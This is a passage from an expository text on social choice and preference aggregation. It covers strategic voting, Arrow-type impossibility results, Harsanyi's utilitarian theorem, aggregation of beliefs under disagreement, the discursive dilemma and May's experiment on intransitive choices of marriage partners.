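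This is encouraging, but the voters had filled in their ballots for a different rule. If they had known that each place was worth points, some of them might have ranked strong rivals of their favorite last. Scotland also uses the single transferable vote to elect several councillors at once in rough proportion to their support, and neither score measures that proportionality. Sana and colleagues doubt that stability and agreement with the majority are what we should most want from political representation.

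### Misreported preferences

In the example with four options, the first voter could get her favourite elected by pretending to like B least. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he intended his scheme for honest people. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that the problem is general. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from every possible combination of rankings, without using chance, and at least three options can win. Then either the winner is always the same person's favourite, or someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The theorem doesn't imply that such opportunities are common, and a voter usually needs to know a good deal about the other votes to exploit them. If preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median favourite avoids this problem too. Papa bear can't make the porridge hotter by exaggerating, because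 his favourite temperature is already above the median, and pretending to like it cold can only make it colder. But in general, we can't assume that people report their true rankings.

### Giving up a transitive result

We could also let the group's preferences be intransitive. A cautious way is to require transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. For example, the group could prefer one option to another only when everyone does, and treat all other pairs as ties. If Jonas ranks three options C, A, B and Ines ranks them B, C, A, they both prefer C to A, so the group does too. But A ties with B, and B ties with C, so the ties are intransitive, as with the cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar.

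Gibbard proved that every rule of this type gives power to an oligarchy. The group adopts any preference that all the oligarchs share, and each oligarch can block any preference she opposes. If everyone is an oligarch, the group is undecided about almost everything, and if only a few people are, the rule is barely better than a dictatorship. Sen concluded in 1995 that some form of arbitrary power remains even if we require only that the group's preferences contain no cycles.

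Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, go further by allowing cycles. They show that a group can still find a best option if it can mix the options, for example by dividing money or time between them or drawing lots. In their example, 100 delegates consider four proposals for a national budget. Majorities prefer A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10, which forms a cycle. D loses to A and C by 80 votes each but beats B by 10.

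Brandl and Brandt assume that a delegate compares two mixtures by imagining a random draw from each, and prefers the mixture whose draw is more likely to be the better one. To compare mixtures for the whole group, we can then average the majority margins. The best mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. Against A, its share of B loses by 40 and its share of C wins by 10, which gives

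⅙ × (−40) + ⅔ × 10 = 0.

It also ties with B and C and beats D, so no majority would replace it with any proposal or mixture of proposals. It gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. For Jonas, Ines and Marta, the same method would give each project a one-in-three chance.

Under these assumptions, this is the only rule that treats everyone alike and satisfies both the Pareto condition and IIA. But it gives the group a best choice, not a ranking. The majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no utility function.

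The assumption about how people compare mixtures is also restrictive. Someone who ranks three proposals in the order A, B, C must prefer a mixture of two thirds A and one third C to B, because she is more likely to get A than C. But if her utilities are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, the mixture has an expected utility of about 0.67, so she should prefer B. Brandl and Brandt prove that if people maximise expected utility, a rule that treats everyone alike can satisfy the conditions only when each person divides the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is then approval voting, which picks the option that the most people find acceptable.

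### Asking for more than rankings

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings. Suppose the three residents grade the projects instead, in a way that matches their rankings.

| | Jonas | Ines | Marta | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | excellent | poor | acceptable | acceptable |
| Park | good | excellent | poor | good |
| Library | poor | acceptable | excellent | acceptable |

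If the group ranks projects by their median grade, the park comes first and the other two tie. This rule always gives a complete and transitive ranking. With an odd number of people, it also satisfies versions of Arrow's other conditions that use grades instead of rankings. For example, the group's ranking of the road against the park depends only on the grades for those two projects. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more refined version called majority judgment. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting.

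The method relies on people using the grades in the same way. The park wins only because Jonas calls it good. If he had called it acceptable, all three projects would have tied, though his ranking would be the same. He may like the park more than Marta likes the road, or he may just grade more generously. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's grading standards can differ widely enough, grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

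Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if we use numerical utilities that measure exactly how strongly each person prefers one option to another, unless we can also compare the strength of different people's preferences.

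## Does measuring the strength of preferences make aggregation possible?

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) discusses Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the fifth is cured and the rest get 1,000 toys each. Four of the five children prefer the first option, but nearly everyone who hears about the illness would choose the second.

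Preferences over gambles contain some information about how strongly people prefer one thing to another. A child who would refuse even a tiny risk of death for one more toy shows that the toy matters very little to her compared with staying alive. Expected utility turns such preferences into numbers, and we might hope to combine people's preferences by adding the numbers.

### Harsanyi's theorem

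In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain conditions adding is the only option. Suppose that

- each person's preferences over a set of gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility,
- the group's preferences over the same gambles, with the same probabilities, also satisfy them, and
- whenever everyone finds two gambles equally good, so does the group.

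Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For two people, Ann and Bob, it is

w₁ × Ann's utility + w₂ × Bob's utility,

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. By the group's preferences, Harsanyi meant one person's judgements about what is best for society, so the theorem doesn't require a group to have a mind of its own.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example in which Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit and care only about their own. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can give a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0 for each of them. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob. The example compares two gambles on a coin toss.

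| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get coconuts |
| Second gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, and each otherwise gets a coconut. They both find the gambles equally good, so the group must too. If two coconuts have a utility of 0 for the group, the gambles can have the same expected utility only if

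W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry),

where W is the group's utility and Ann's fruit comes first. So the group's utility splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so the group must be as well. W(apple, coconut) is therefore 0.6 times W(banana, coconut), or 0.6w₁, where w₁ = W(banana, coconut) is Ann's weight. The same reasoning gives 0.8w₂ for Bob, so the total is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂.

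This version of the proof assumes that we can give Ann any fruit without changing Bob's. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption without stating it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, later proofs do without it, but then the weights may not be unique.

The conditions so far allow a weight to be zero or negative. For example, a group that always wanted the opposite of what Ann wants, and ignored Bob, would still be indifferent whenever both of them were. To rule this out, we need a stronger Pareto condition, under which the group must prefer one gamble to another if everyone finds it at least as good and someone prefers it. The group must then prefer giving Ann a banana instead of a coconut when Bob's fruit is unchanged, so her weight must be positive.

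The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it takes people's preferences as given and doesn't require the weights to stay the same, or to follow any rule, when those preferences change.

### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose Ann and Bob have these utilities for four options.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Bob's weight is 1 and Ann's is w, A scores w and B scores 0.05w + 1, so A wins if w is above about 1.05 and B wins if it is lower. The theorem doesn't determine w. It rules out C and D, but the stronger Pareto condition already does that, since B is at least as good as either for both people and better for at least one.

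The theorem adds consistency between choices. If the group finds A and B equally good, Ann's weight must be about 1.05, and the same weight must apply to every other conflict between her and Bob.

The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so giving everyone a weight of 1 means nothing until we decide what size of gain to Ann counts the same as a given gain to Bob. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding utilities requires us to compare people's gains and losses, but not how well off they are overall. Adding 10 to all of Ann's utilities would raise every option's total by the same amount, so the ranking of the options would not change.

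Philosophers disagree about how the theorem bears on such comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought it assumed them, while Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a group ranking we had already judged fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who holds that the theorem neither assumes nor implies them. Harsanyi compared the weights to subjective probabilities. A rational person must act as if she had assigned probabilities to uncertain events, even without enough evidence to settle what they should be. Likewise, anyone who makes consistent choices for a group must act as if she had compared its members' gains and losses, though two people could do this with completely different weights.

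### Scaling everyone's utilities in the same way

One way to choose the weights is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale. Relative utilitarianism sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds up the utilities for each option. Ann's and Bob's numbers are already on this scale, so B wins by 1.05 to 1.

Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.43 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob. If we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, A wins with a score of 1/0.43, or about 2.35, while B gets about 0.12 from Ann and 2 from Bob, or 2.12 in total. Equalising the variances reduces Bob's weight relative to Ann's because his utilities are all at the ends of his scale, which gives them the largest possible variance.

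Both methods could claim to give people an equal say, and they choose different options. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) object that picking any scaling rule would be arbitrary without an argument for it over the others. They note that Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for equal variance, though in work on how to weigh rival moral theories.

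Peitler and Schlag have an argument for relative utilitarianism. They require the group's preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the stronger Pareto condition and anonymity, which means that swapping people's preferences around makes no difference. They then point out that Arrow made two further demands. The ranking of the available options must not depend on people's preferences about unavailable ones, and removing an option must not change how the group ranks the rest. No rule can meet all of these requirements. If we weaken the second demand just enough, we have to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the available options. If we weaken the first instead, we have to scale them over all possible options. (Both proofs require a minimum number of possible options, which is 14 for five people.)

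The choice between these two versions changes which option wins in the kindergarten. If we consider only the two available options, each child's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. Now suppose we also consider options in which one of the other children dies. If death scores 0 for each child, 1,000 toys scores 0.999 and 1,001 toys scores 1, then curing the fifth child wins by 4.996 to 4.

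Considering more options helps here, but it also lets options nobody would choose affect the result. Suppose we add an option E to Ann and Bob's list. Ann finds it as bad as C and D, and for Bob it is as far below A as A is below B. Bob's scale now extends down to E, so his score for A rises to 0.5 while B stays at 1. A now beats B by 1.5 to 1.05, even though E is the worst option for both. Equal variance has the same problem. If we remove D, which is also useless to both, from the original list, the winner changes from A to B, with B ahead by about 2.23 to 2.17.

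Greaves and Lederman add that some people have more at stake than others. If Kate cares a lot about ice-cream flavours and John hardly cares, scaling their utilities to the same range over the available flavours treats them as caring equally. Scaling over every conceivable option avoids this, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst conceivable lives is equally large for everyone. Greaves and Lederman find it less obvious that this assumption is wrong, but they doubt that the question of which options are possible has a precise enough answer.

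### Comparing welfare directly

We could try to find out who gains more instead of choosing a scale by formula. Some economists have treated such questions as meaningless because choices alone can't answer them. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that, by this standard, it would also be meaningless to ask whether a person in an experiment has thoughts and feelings or is only programmed to act as if she did.

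In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparing people's gains in happiness by counting the smallest increases each person can notice. If Ann can distinguish 40 such steps between two situations and Bob only 20, Ann's gain would be twice as large. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, this assumes that only happiness matters and that one noticeable step is worth the same to everyone. Under these assumptions, a person who can notice smaller increases in happiness would benefit more from the same rise in income.

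Harsanyi thought that we could compare different people's gains by imagining their lives. If he had a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he would ask which of his friends would enjoy it most. People enjoy different things, but he assumed that their upbringing, experiences and genes explain the differences, so in principle a single function could give the utility that anyone with given characteristics would get from any situation. We know little about this function, so we will often misjudge people, especially those from other cultures. Harsanyi admitted that he might never know whether admirers of some obscure abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. He argued that our ignorance makes these comparisons unreliable but not meaningless.

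Someone might prefer being Ann with option A to being Bob with option B. Philosophers call this an extended preference, and we can use such preferences to find the missing weight. Suppose Marta imagines having an even chance of being Ann or Bob, with all of that person's tastes, and finds A and B equally good. On her scale, what Ann loses in a move from A to B must equal what Bob gains. Ann loses 0.95 of her units and Bob gains 1 of his, so Ann's weight must be 1/0.95, or about 1.05 times Bob's.

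But Jonas may prefer A when he imagines the same thing, which implies a higher weight for Ann. Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same extended preferences, but most philosophers who work on them now think that people's would differ. If they differ, we would have to combine Marta's and Jonas's extended preferences before we could use them to combine Ann's and Bob's ordinary ones.

Greaves and Lederman show that this brings back a problem like Arrow's. Under the simplest rule, one life is at least as good as another only if everyone agrees that it is. But if a single person thinks education is bad, an educated life can't rank above an uneducated one that is otherwise the same. In a large population, almost no two lives would be comparable.

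Other rules do no better if they satisfy a few plausible conditions. Suppose that "better off than" is transitive, that the rule follows unanimous preferences and treats people alike, and that it can handle a wide enough variety of extended preferences. Suppose also that how it ranks two lives depends only on people's preferences between those two. Greaves and Lederman prove that everyone then has a veto, meaning that if even one person prefers the first life, the rule can't rank the second above it. The theorem doesn't assume that all lives are comparable, so leaving some pairs unranked doesn't avoid the result. Replacing rankings with utilities doesn't help unless we give up the last condition.

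Greaves and Lederman recommend giving it up. We could then use the Borda rule, which awards points for places in a ranking. But if we accept that rule, we could apply it to Ann's and Bob's ordinary preferences without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. Greaves and Lederman find it more promising to look for the ranking that disagrees with people's extended preferences as rarely as possible, counting every pair of lives and every person. They don't have a version of this rule that uses utilities, and we would need one to compare gains. They also doubt, for other reasons, that extended preferences can solve the problem at all.

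### Is adding utilities fair?

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's conditions leave no room for fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a kidney, only one is available, and the group considers giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob equally good. Independence then requires the group to consider tossing a coin for the kidney as good as simply giving it to Ann. If the kidney is worth 1 to each of them, the expected total is 1 in both cases. But tossing a coin seems better, because it gives Bob a chance.

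Broome replies that being treated unfairly is itself bad for Bob, so we should include it in the description of the outcome. If missing out after a fair toss is worth 0.1 to either Ann or Bob, and missing out without a chance is worth 0, the toss has an expected total of 1.1 and giving the kidney straight to Ann has a total of 1. This saves the theorem, but it makes fairness count only when it is good for someone. If we are adding up preferences and neither Ann nor Bob cares about having a fair chance, it can't count in the group's preferences either.

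Equality raises a difficulty for the Pareto condition rather than for independence. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either a banana each or a coconut each, and another gives one of them a banana and the other a coconut. Each has an even chance of a banana either way, so the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent. But the second toss is certain to leave one of them worse off than the other. As Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. A defender of the condition can reply that neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to prefer the first toss for their own sake. This won't persuade someone who thinks that inequality can be bad even when it is not worse for anyone.

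### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed that his theorem gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem describe preferences over gambles and need not measure welfare.

Suppose we had an independent measure of welfare, and that Ann and Bob each dislike risk so much that their utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, Ann and Bob get 5 units of welfare each. In the other, Ann gets 10 and Bob gets none. A utilitarian would find the two outcomes equally good. With equal weights, the sum of utilities is √5 + √5, or about 4.47, for the equal outcome and √10, or about 3.16, for the unequal one. So the group would prefer the equal outcome, as if it gave priority to people who are worse off.

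Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "welfare" had no exact numerical meaning, so there may be no independent measure of welfare that utility could fail to match. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her view with boxes in a warehouse. We can often tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume, and we have to decide which. Greaves thinks Harsanyi made a similar decision about welfare, and that his critics are disputing what the word means.

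Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept that an independent measure might exist and try to show that it would agree with Harsanyi's. They imagine an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, and assume we can extend her ranking to gambles while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and the Pareto condition. They prove that each person's utility must then be a straight-line function of that person's welfare, so it can't be, for example, the square root of welfare. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must therefore maximise a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights.

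The proof is less useful against Sen than it seems, because he could deny that the observer's ranking can be extended in this way. With the square-root utilities, Ann would prefer 5 units of welfare for certain to an even chance of 12 or nothing. An observer who maximised expected total welfare would choose the gamble for her, which violates the Pareto condition. By assuming that an extension exists, Fleurbaey and Mongin rule out the kind of case Sen had in mind.

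The objection matters less if we only want to combine preferences. A weighted sum of utilities is a coherent utility function whether or not it measures welfare. But we can't justify a particular set of weights by saying they maximise welfare unless we can show how utility and welfare are related.

### What if people violate the axioms?

The theorem applies only if everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility, and in the panels described earlier hardly anyone's choices fitted it exactly.

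One person who violates independence can make the whole group violate it. Suppose Ann does so in Allais's two pairs of gambles, and Bob finds the options in each pair equally good. The stronger Pareto condition then requires the group to choose as Ann does, so no utility function can represent the group's preferences by expected utility. To keep the theorem, we would have to correct Ann's preferences or ignore them.

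Harsanyi knew that people sometimes violate the axioms. In his notes to the 1955 paper, he suggested using their "true" preferences instead, the ones they would show if they had perfect information and reasoned with perfect logic and care. He thought it should not be too difficult, "with some ingenuity", to give these conditions a practical meaning. But if Ann still makes the choices Allais described after careful thought, as some participants in experiments do, her true preferences may violate independence too.

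## What happens when people disagree about facts as well as about what they want?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probability to each event. That works for coin tosses, but people seldom agree on how likely a war or a recession is. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) observes that much disagreement is about how to reach shared goals, such as peace and prosperity.

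### The duel

They give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either could back down. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −2 and not fighting is worth 0. (The original example uses −5 for losing.) Each man thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−2) = 0.55.

This is more than 0, so both want to fight.

An observer who adds up the two men's utilities will prefer that they not duel. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −2, so the total is −1 no matter how likely she thinks each man is to win. Since both men want to duel, her preference violates the Pareto condition.

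Unequal weights would help her only if she took one man's side. If she counts one man's utilities three times as much as the other's, the weighted total is 1 if the man she favours wins and −5 if he loses. She will then prefer the duel only if she thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, which is almost as high as his own estimate.

Each man wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above two thirds. If both want to fight, at least one of them is wrong, because they can't both have such a good chance. They want opposite outcomes, but they agree to fight because each expects to win. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side expects to have more than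 two thirds of the votes.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a shared preference should influence an observer only through people's reasons for it. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want their traditional way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. An outside organisation that funded the bridge because everyone wants it would be relying on contradictory reasons.

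Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement to duel is no reason for anyone else to think the duel a good thing. They don't claim that anyone should stop it, so one could accept their argument and still believe that people are entitled to what they all choose, whatever their reasons.

### Why the group must copy one person

The duel is an example of a general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assumed that a group bases its beliefs only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that it never picks an option when everyone would prefer another. They proved that, under these assumptions, one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

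Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that the group handles beliefs and values separately. For two people, his conditions are:

- Each person maximises expected utility, using their own probabilities and utilities.
- The group also maximises expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function.
- If both people prefer one option to another, so does the group.
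- The two people give some event different probabilities, and neither person's utility function is just a rescaled or inverted version of the other's.
- The value of an outcome to someone doesn't depend on which event brings it about.

The group must then have the same probabilities and preferences as one of the two people. The result extends to larger groups if no one's probabilities or utilities are a weighted combination of other people's.

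We can see why by returning to Ann and Bob, who each want a banana and not a coconut. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. They also have a wheel of fortune whose odds they agree on. There are two options, and Bob gets a coconut in both.

- Ann gets a banana if it rains, and otherwise a coconut.
- Ann gets a banana if the wheel lands on a section covering 80% of it, and otherwise a coconut.

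Ann and Bob each find these equally good, so the group must too. If it preferred one, we could improve the other very slightly for both people, and the group would still prefer the option that everyone now thinks is worse. So if the group cares at all whether Ann gets a banana, it must give rain a probability of 80%. By the same argument with Bob's fruit, if it cares whether Bob gets a banana, it must give rain a probability of 40%. It can't give rain both probabilities, so it has to ignore one person and copy the other.

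Under the stronger Pareto condition, even copying one person's preferences fails, because the group must take both Ann's and Bob's into account. No group preference then meets all the conditions.

The problem disappears if we drop the last condition on the list. The group could then add up each person's expected utility, calculated with that person's own beliefs. A banana for Ann if it rains would count for 0.8, and one for Bob would count for 0.4. If it stays dry, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.6. This rule respects every unanimous preference, including the preference for the duel. But the group acts as if Ann's banana were worth twice as much as Bob's when it rains and a third as much when it's dry, and we can't say how likely the group thinks rain is. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, considers this unacceptable and shows that versions of the impossibility return once we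 add enough structure to separate the group's beliefs from its values.

### Respecting unanimity only when people share beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prefer to weaken the Pareto condition. Their restricted version applies only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. If everyone finds two such options equally good, the group must too. They proved that a group that maximises expected utility satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of its members' probabilities and its utility function is a weighted combination of theirs. (Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights.)

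The restricted condition surprisingly leads to averaging, even though it doesn't mention it. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely. Everyone finds a bet on that event as good as the same bet against it, so the group must as well, which means it must also give the event a probability of 50%. The rest of the proof extends this result to all other events.

The argument about rain fails under the restricted condition because Ann and Bob disagree about the chance of rain. The group can put that chance at 60% and give weight to both of them. In the duel, averaging the two men's beliefs gives each a 50% chance of winning, so the group opposes the fight.

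One cost is that the group may oppose someone's choice when nobody else is affected. Suppose Ann can have either a banana if it rains or a 70% chance of a banana on the wheel. She thinks rain is 80% likely, so she prefers to bet on it. Bob thinks it is 40% likely but doesn't mind which she gets. The group averages their estimates to 60%, so it prefers the wheel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) defended this kind of result in an earlier version of their paper. In their example, Mary picks the cup she thinks holds coffee, while everyone else is convinced it holds tea, which she likes less. Nobody else cares which cup she takes, so the ordinary Pareto condition would make society prefer her choice, which Gilboa and his coauthors find unjustified. Their verdict is easier to accept for Mary, whom everyone else thinks mistaken, than for Ann, whose estimate the group has merely averaged with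 Bob's.

A more serious difficulty is that beliefs can be misleading even when people share them. Mongin illustrates this with an urn, with numbers added here. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both balls are white. Each of them now thinks there is only a 10% chance that they drew an even number of white balls in total, because the other person probably drew a black one, so the average of their beliefs is also 10%. But anyone who hears both estimates can work out that both balls were white, and that the number is therefore even, because a person who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%.

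Pivato and Tchouante (2024) similarly object in *Bayesian social aggregation* that the restricted Pareto condition can force the group to go against what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information. They add that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool the information. Averaging therefore seems most defensible when people have the same evidence but interpret it differently.

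### Ruling out bets

The restricted condition also doesn't cover some agreements that seem good. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. They disagree about the odds, so the restricted condition doesn't apply to their deal.

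Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use this example to support a different condition, that the group should follow a unanimous preference if everyone would still have it under some single set of probabilities. At Barry's 30%, he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $800,000, and Agnes gains because she risks nothing. They would both want the deal at any probability of success above one in six, so it meets the condition.

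The duel fails the test, because no probability gives both men a better than two-thirds chance of winning. Bets fail it too. Suppose one person thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, another thinks the chance is one third, and each stakes a dollar on being right. Each expects to end up with about $1.33 on average. But one can win only what the other loses, so no shared belief would make both of them want to bet. By contrast, when someone who prefers apples trades with someone who prefers bananas, both can gain without either being mistaken.

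To apply this test, we need to know people's utilities but not their beliefs. This is convenient, but a deal can then pass because of a probability that nobody believes. Other economists have required the shared probability to lie within the range of people's own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if any one person can be wrong about the odds, they could all be wrong.

The no-betting condition only determines which unanimous preferences to accept. It doesn't apply when Ann wants one thing and Bob wants another, so it can't produce a utility function for the group by itself.

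### Giving the group several sets of probabilities

Another response is to let society hold more than one probability for each event. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) give society a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of people's own. Society then no longer maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense.

In a model that Eric Danan and colleagues studied in 2016, each person also has a range of probabilities. They rank one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the range, so their preferences are often incomplete. If the group ranks options in the same way and obeys the full Pareto condition, it can give weight to everyone only if they all find at least one set of probabilities plausible. For example, if Ann puts the chance of rain between 50% and 90% and Bob puts it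 between 30% and 60%, the group can use any range between 50% and 60%.

This workaround works less well if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) proves that the group can then give weight to everyone's preferences only if they all find the same set of probabilities most plausible. If 70% seems most plausible to Ann and 69% to Bob, the group has to ignore one of them, however much their ranges overlap.

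Spurious unanimity can also return when people have the same range of beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians who both put the chance of an international development between 20% and 80%. A reform would be worth 30 to one of them if the development happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse to the other. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither politician can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each expects to gain from the reform at one end of the range. If the group respects this shared reluctance, it can't say that the status quo is at least as good either. But the reform's total value is −40 whether or not the development happens, so an observer who added up their utilities would reject it, just as she would reject the duel.

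### The discursive dilemma

Groups run into trouble with yes-or-no beliefs too, even if we ignore what their members want. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid (P) and the defendant did something it prohibited (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
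| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and denies that both are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group of at least two people judges P, Q, "P and Q" and the negations of these claims. No rule for combining their judgements satisfies all of the following conditions:

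- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements. (A person's judgements are complete if she accepts either each claim or its negation.)
- Collective rationality: the group's judgements are also complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on people's judgements of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

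The table is enough to prove this for three judges. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". By anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat these three claims alike. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it rejects all three, by completeness it accepts "P and Q" while rejecting P, which is also a contradiction. The proof is simpler for an even number of judges. If they split equally over P, P and its negation have the same support, so the group must accept both or neither.

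The usual solution is to give up systematicity. In the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on P and Q and then derive the verdict from the results, so they find the defendant liable. The group's judgements are always consistent, and the court can give reasons for its decision. But the result depends on which claims we treat as premises. If the judges voted on P and on "P and Q" instead, they would accept the former and reject the latter, and would have to conclude that Q is false. The law may specify which questions are basic for a court, but for most beliefs nothing determines which ones are.

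The procedure can also overrule a unanimous verdict. Suppose liability depends on three claims all being true, and each of three judges rejects a different one. All three judges find the defendant not liable, but each claim has a majority of two to one, so a court that votes on the claims separately finds the defendant liable. Mongin (2008) proved that a dictatorship can result even from a weaker condition than systematicity if the group must respect unanimous judgements. He blames the unanimity requirement for this result, which he compares to spurious unanimity. In the example above, the judges agree on the verdict for different reasons.

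Unlike a court, which has to answer yes or no, a group that only needs probabilities can avoid the dilemma. If each judge is certain of their answers, the judges' average probabilities are ⅔ for P, ⅔ for Q and ⅓ for both together. These obey the laws of probability, and the group can use them to calculate expected utilities. As in the preface paradox, the contradiction appears only if we turn probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs, here by counting anything above a half as a yes.

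## Can one person's conflicting preferences be combined into one utility function?

A person can disagree with herself much as judges or voters disagree with one another. If Marta is looking for a flat, the cheapest may be far from her work and the closest may be expensive. We can treat her ranking of the flats by rent and her ranking by travel time as the votes of two different people. The theorems about groups may then also limit how one person can combine her own rankings.

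### Choosing a partner by three criteria

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

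Seventeen students chose partner X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Nobody chose the opposite cycle. May's explanation was that they preferred whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with criteria in place of voters. May argued that in many economic situations utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately.

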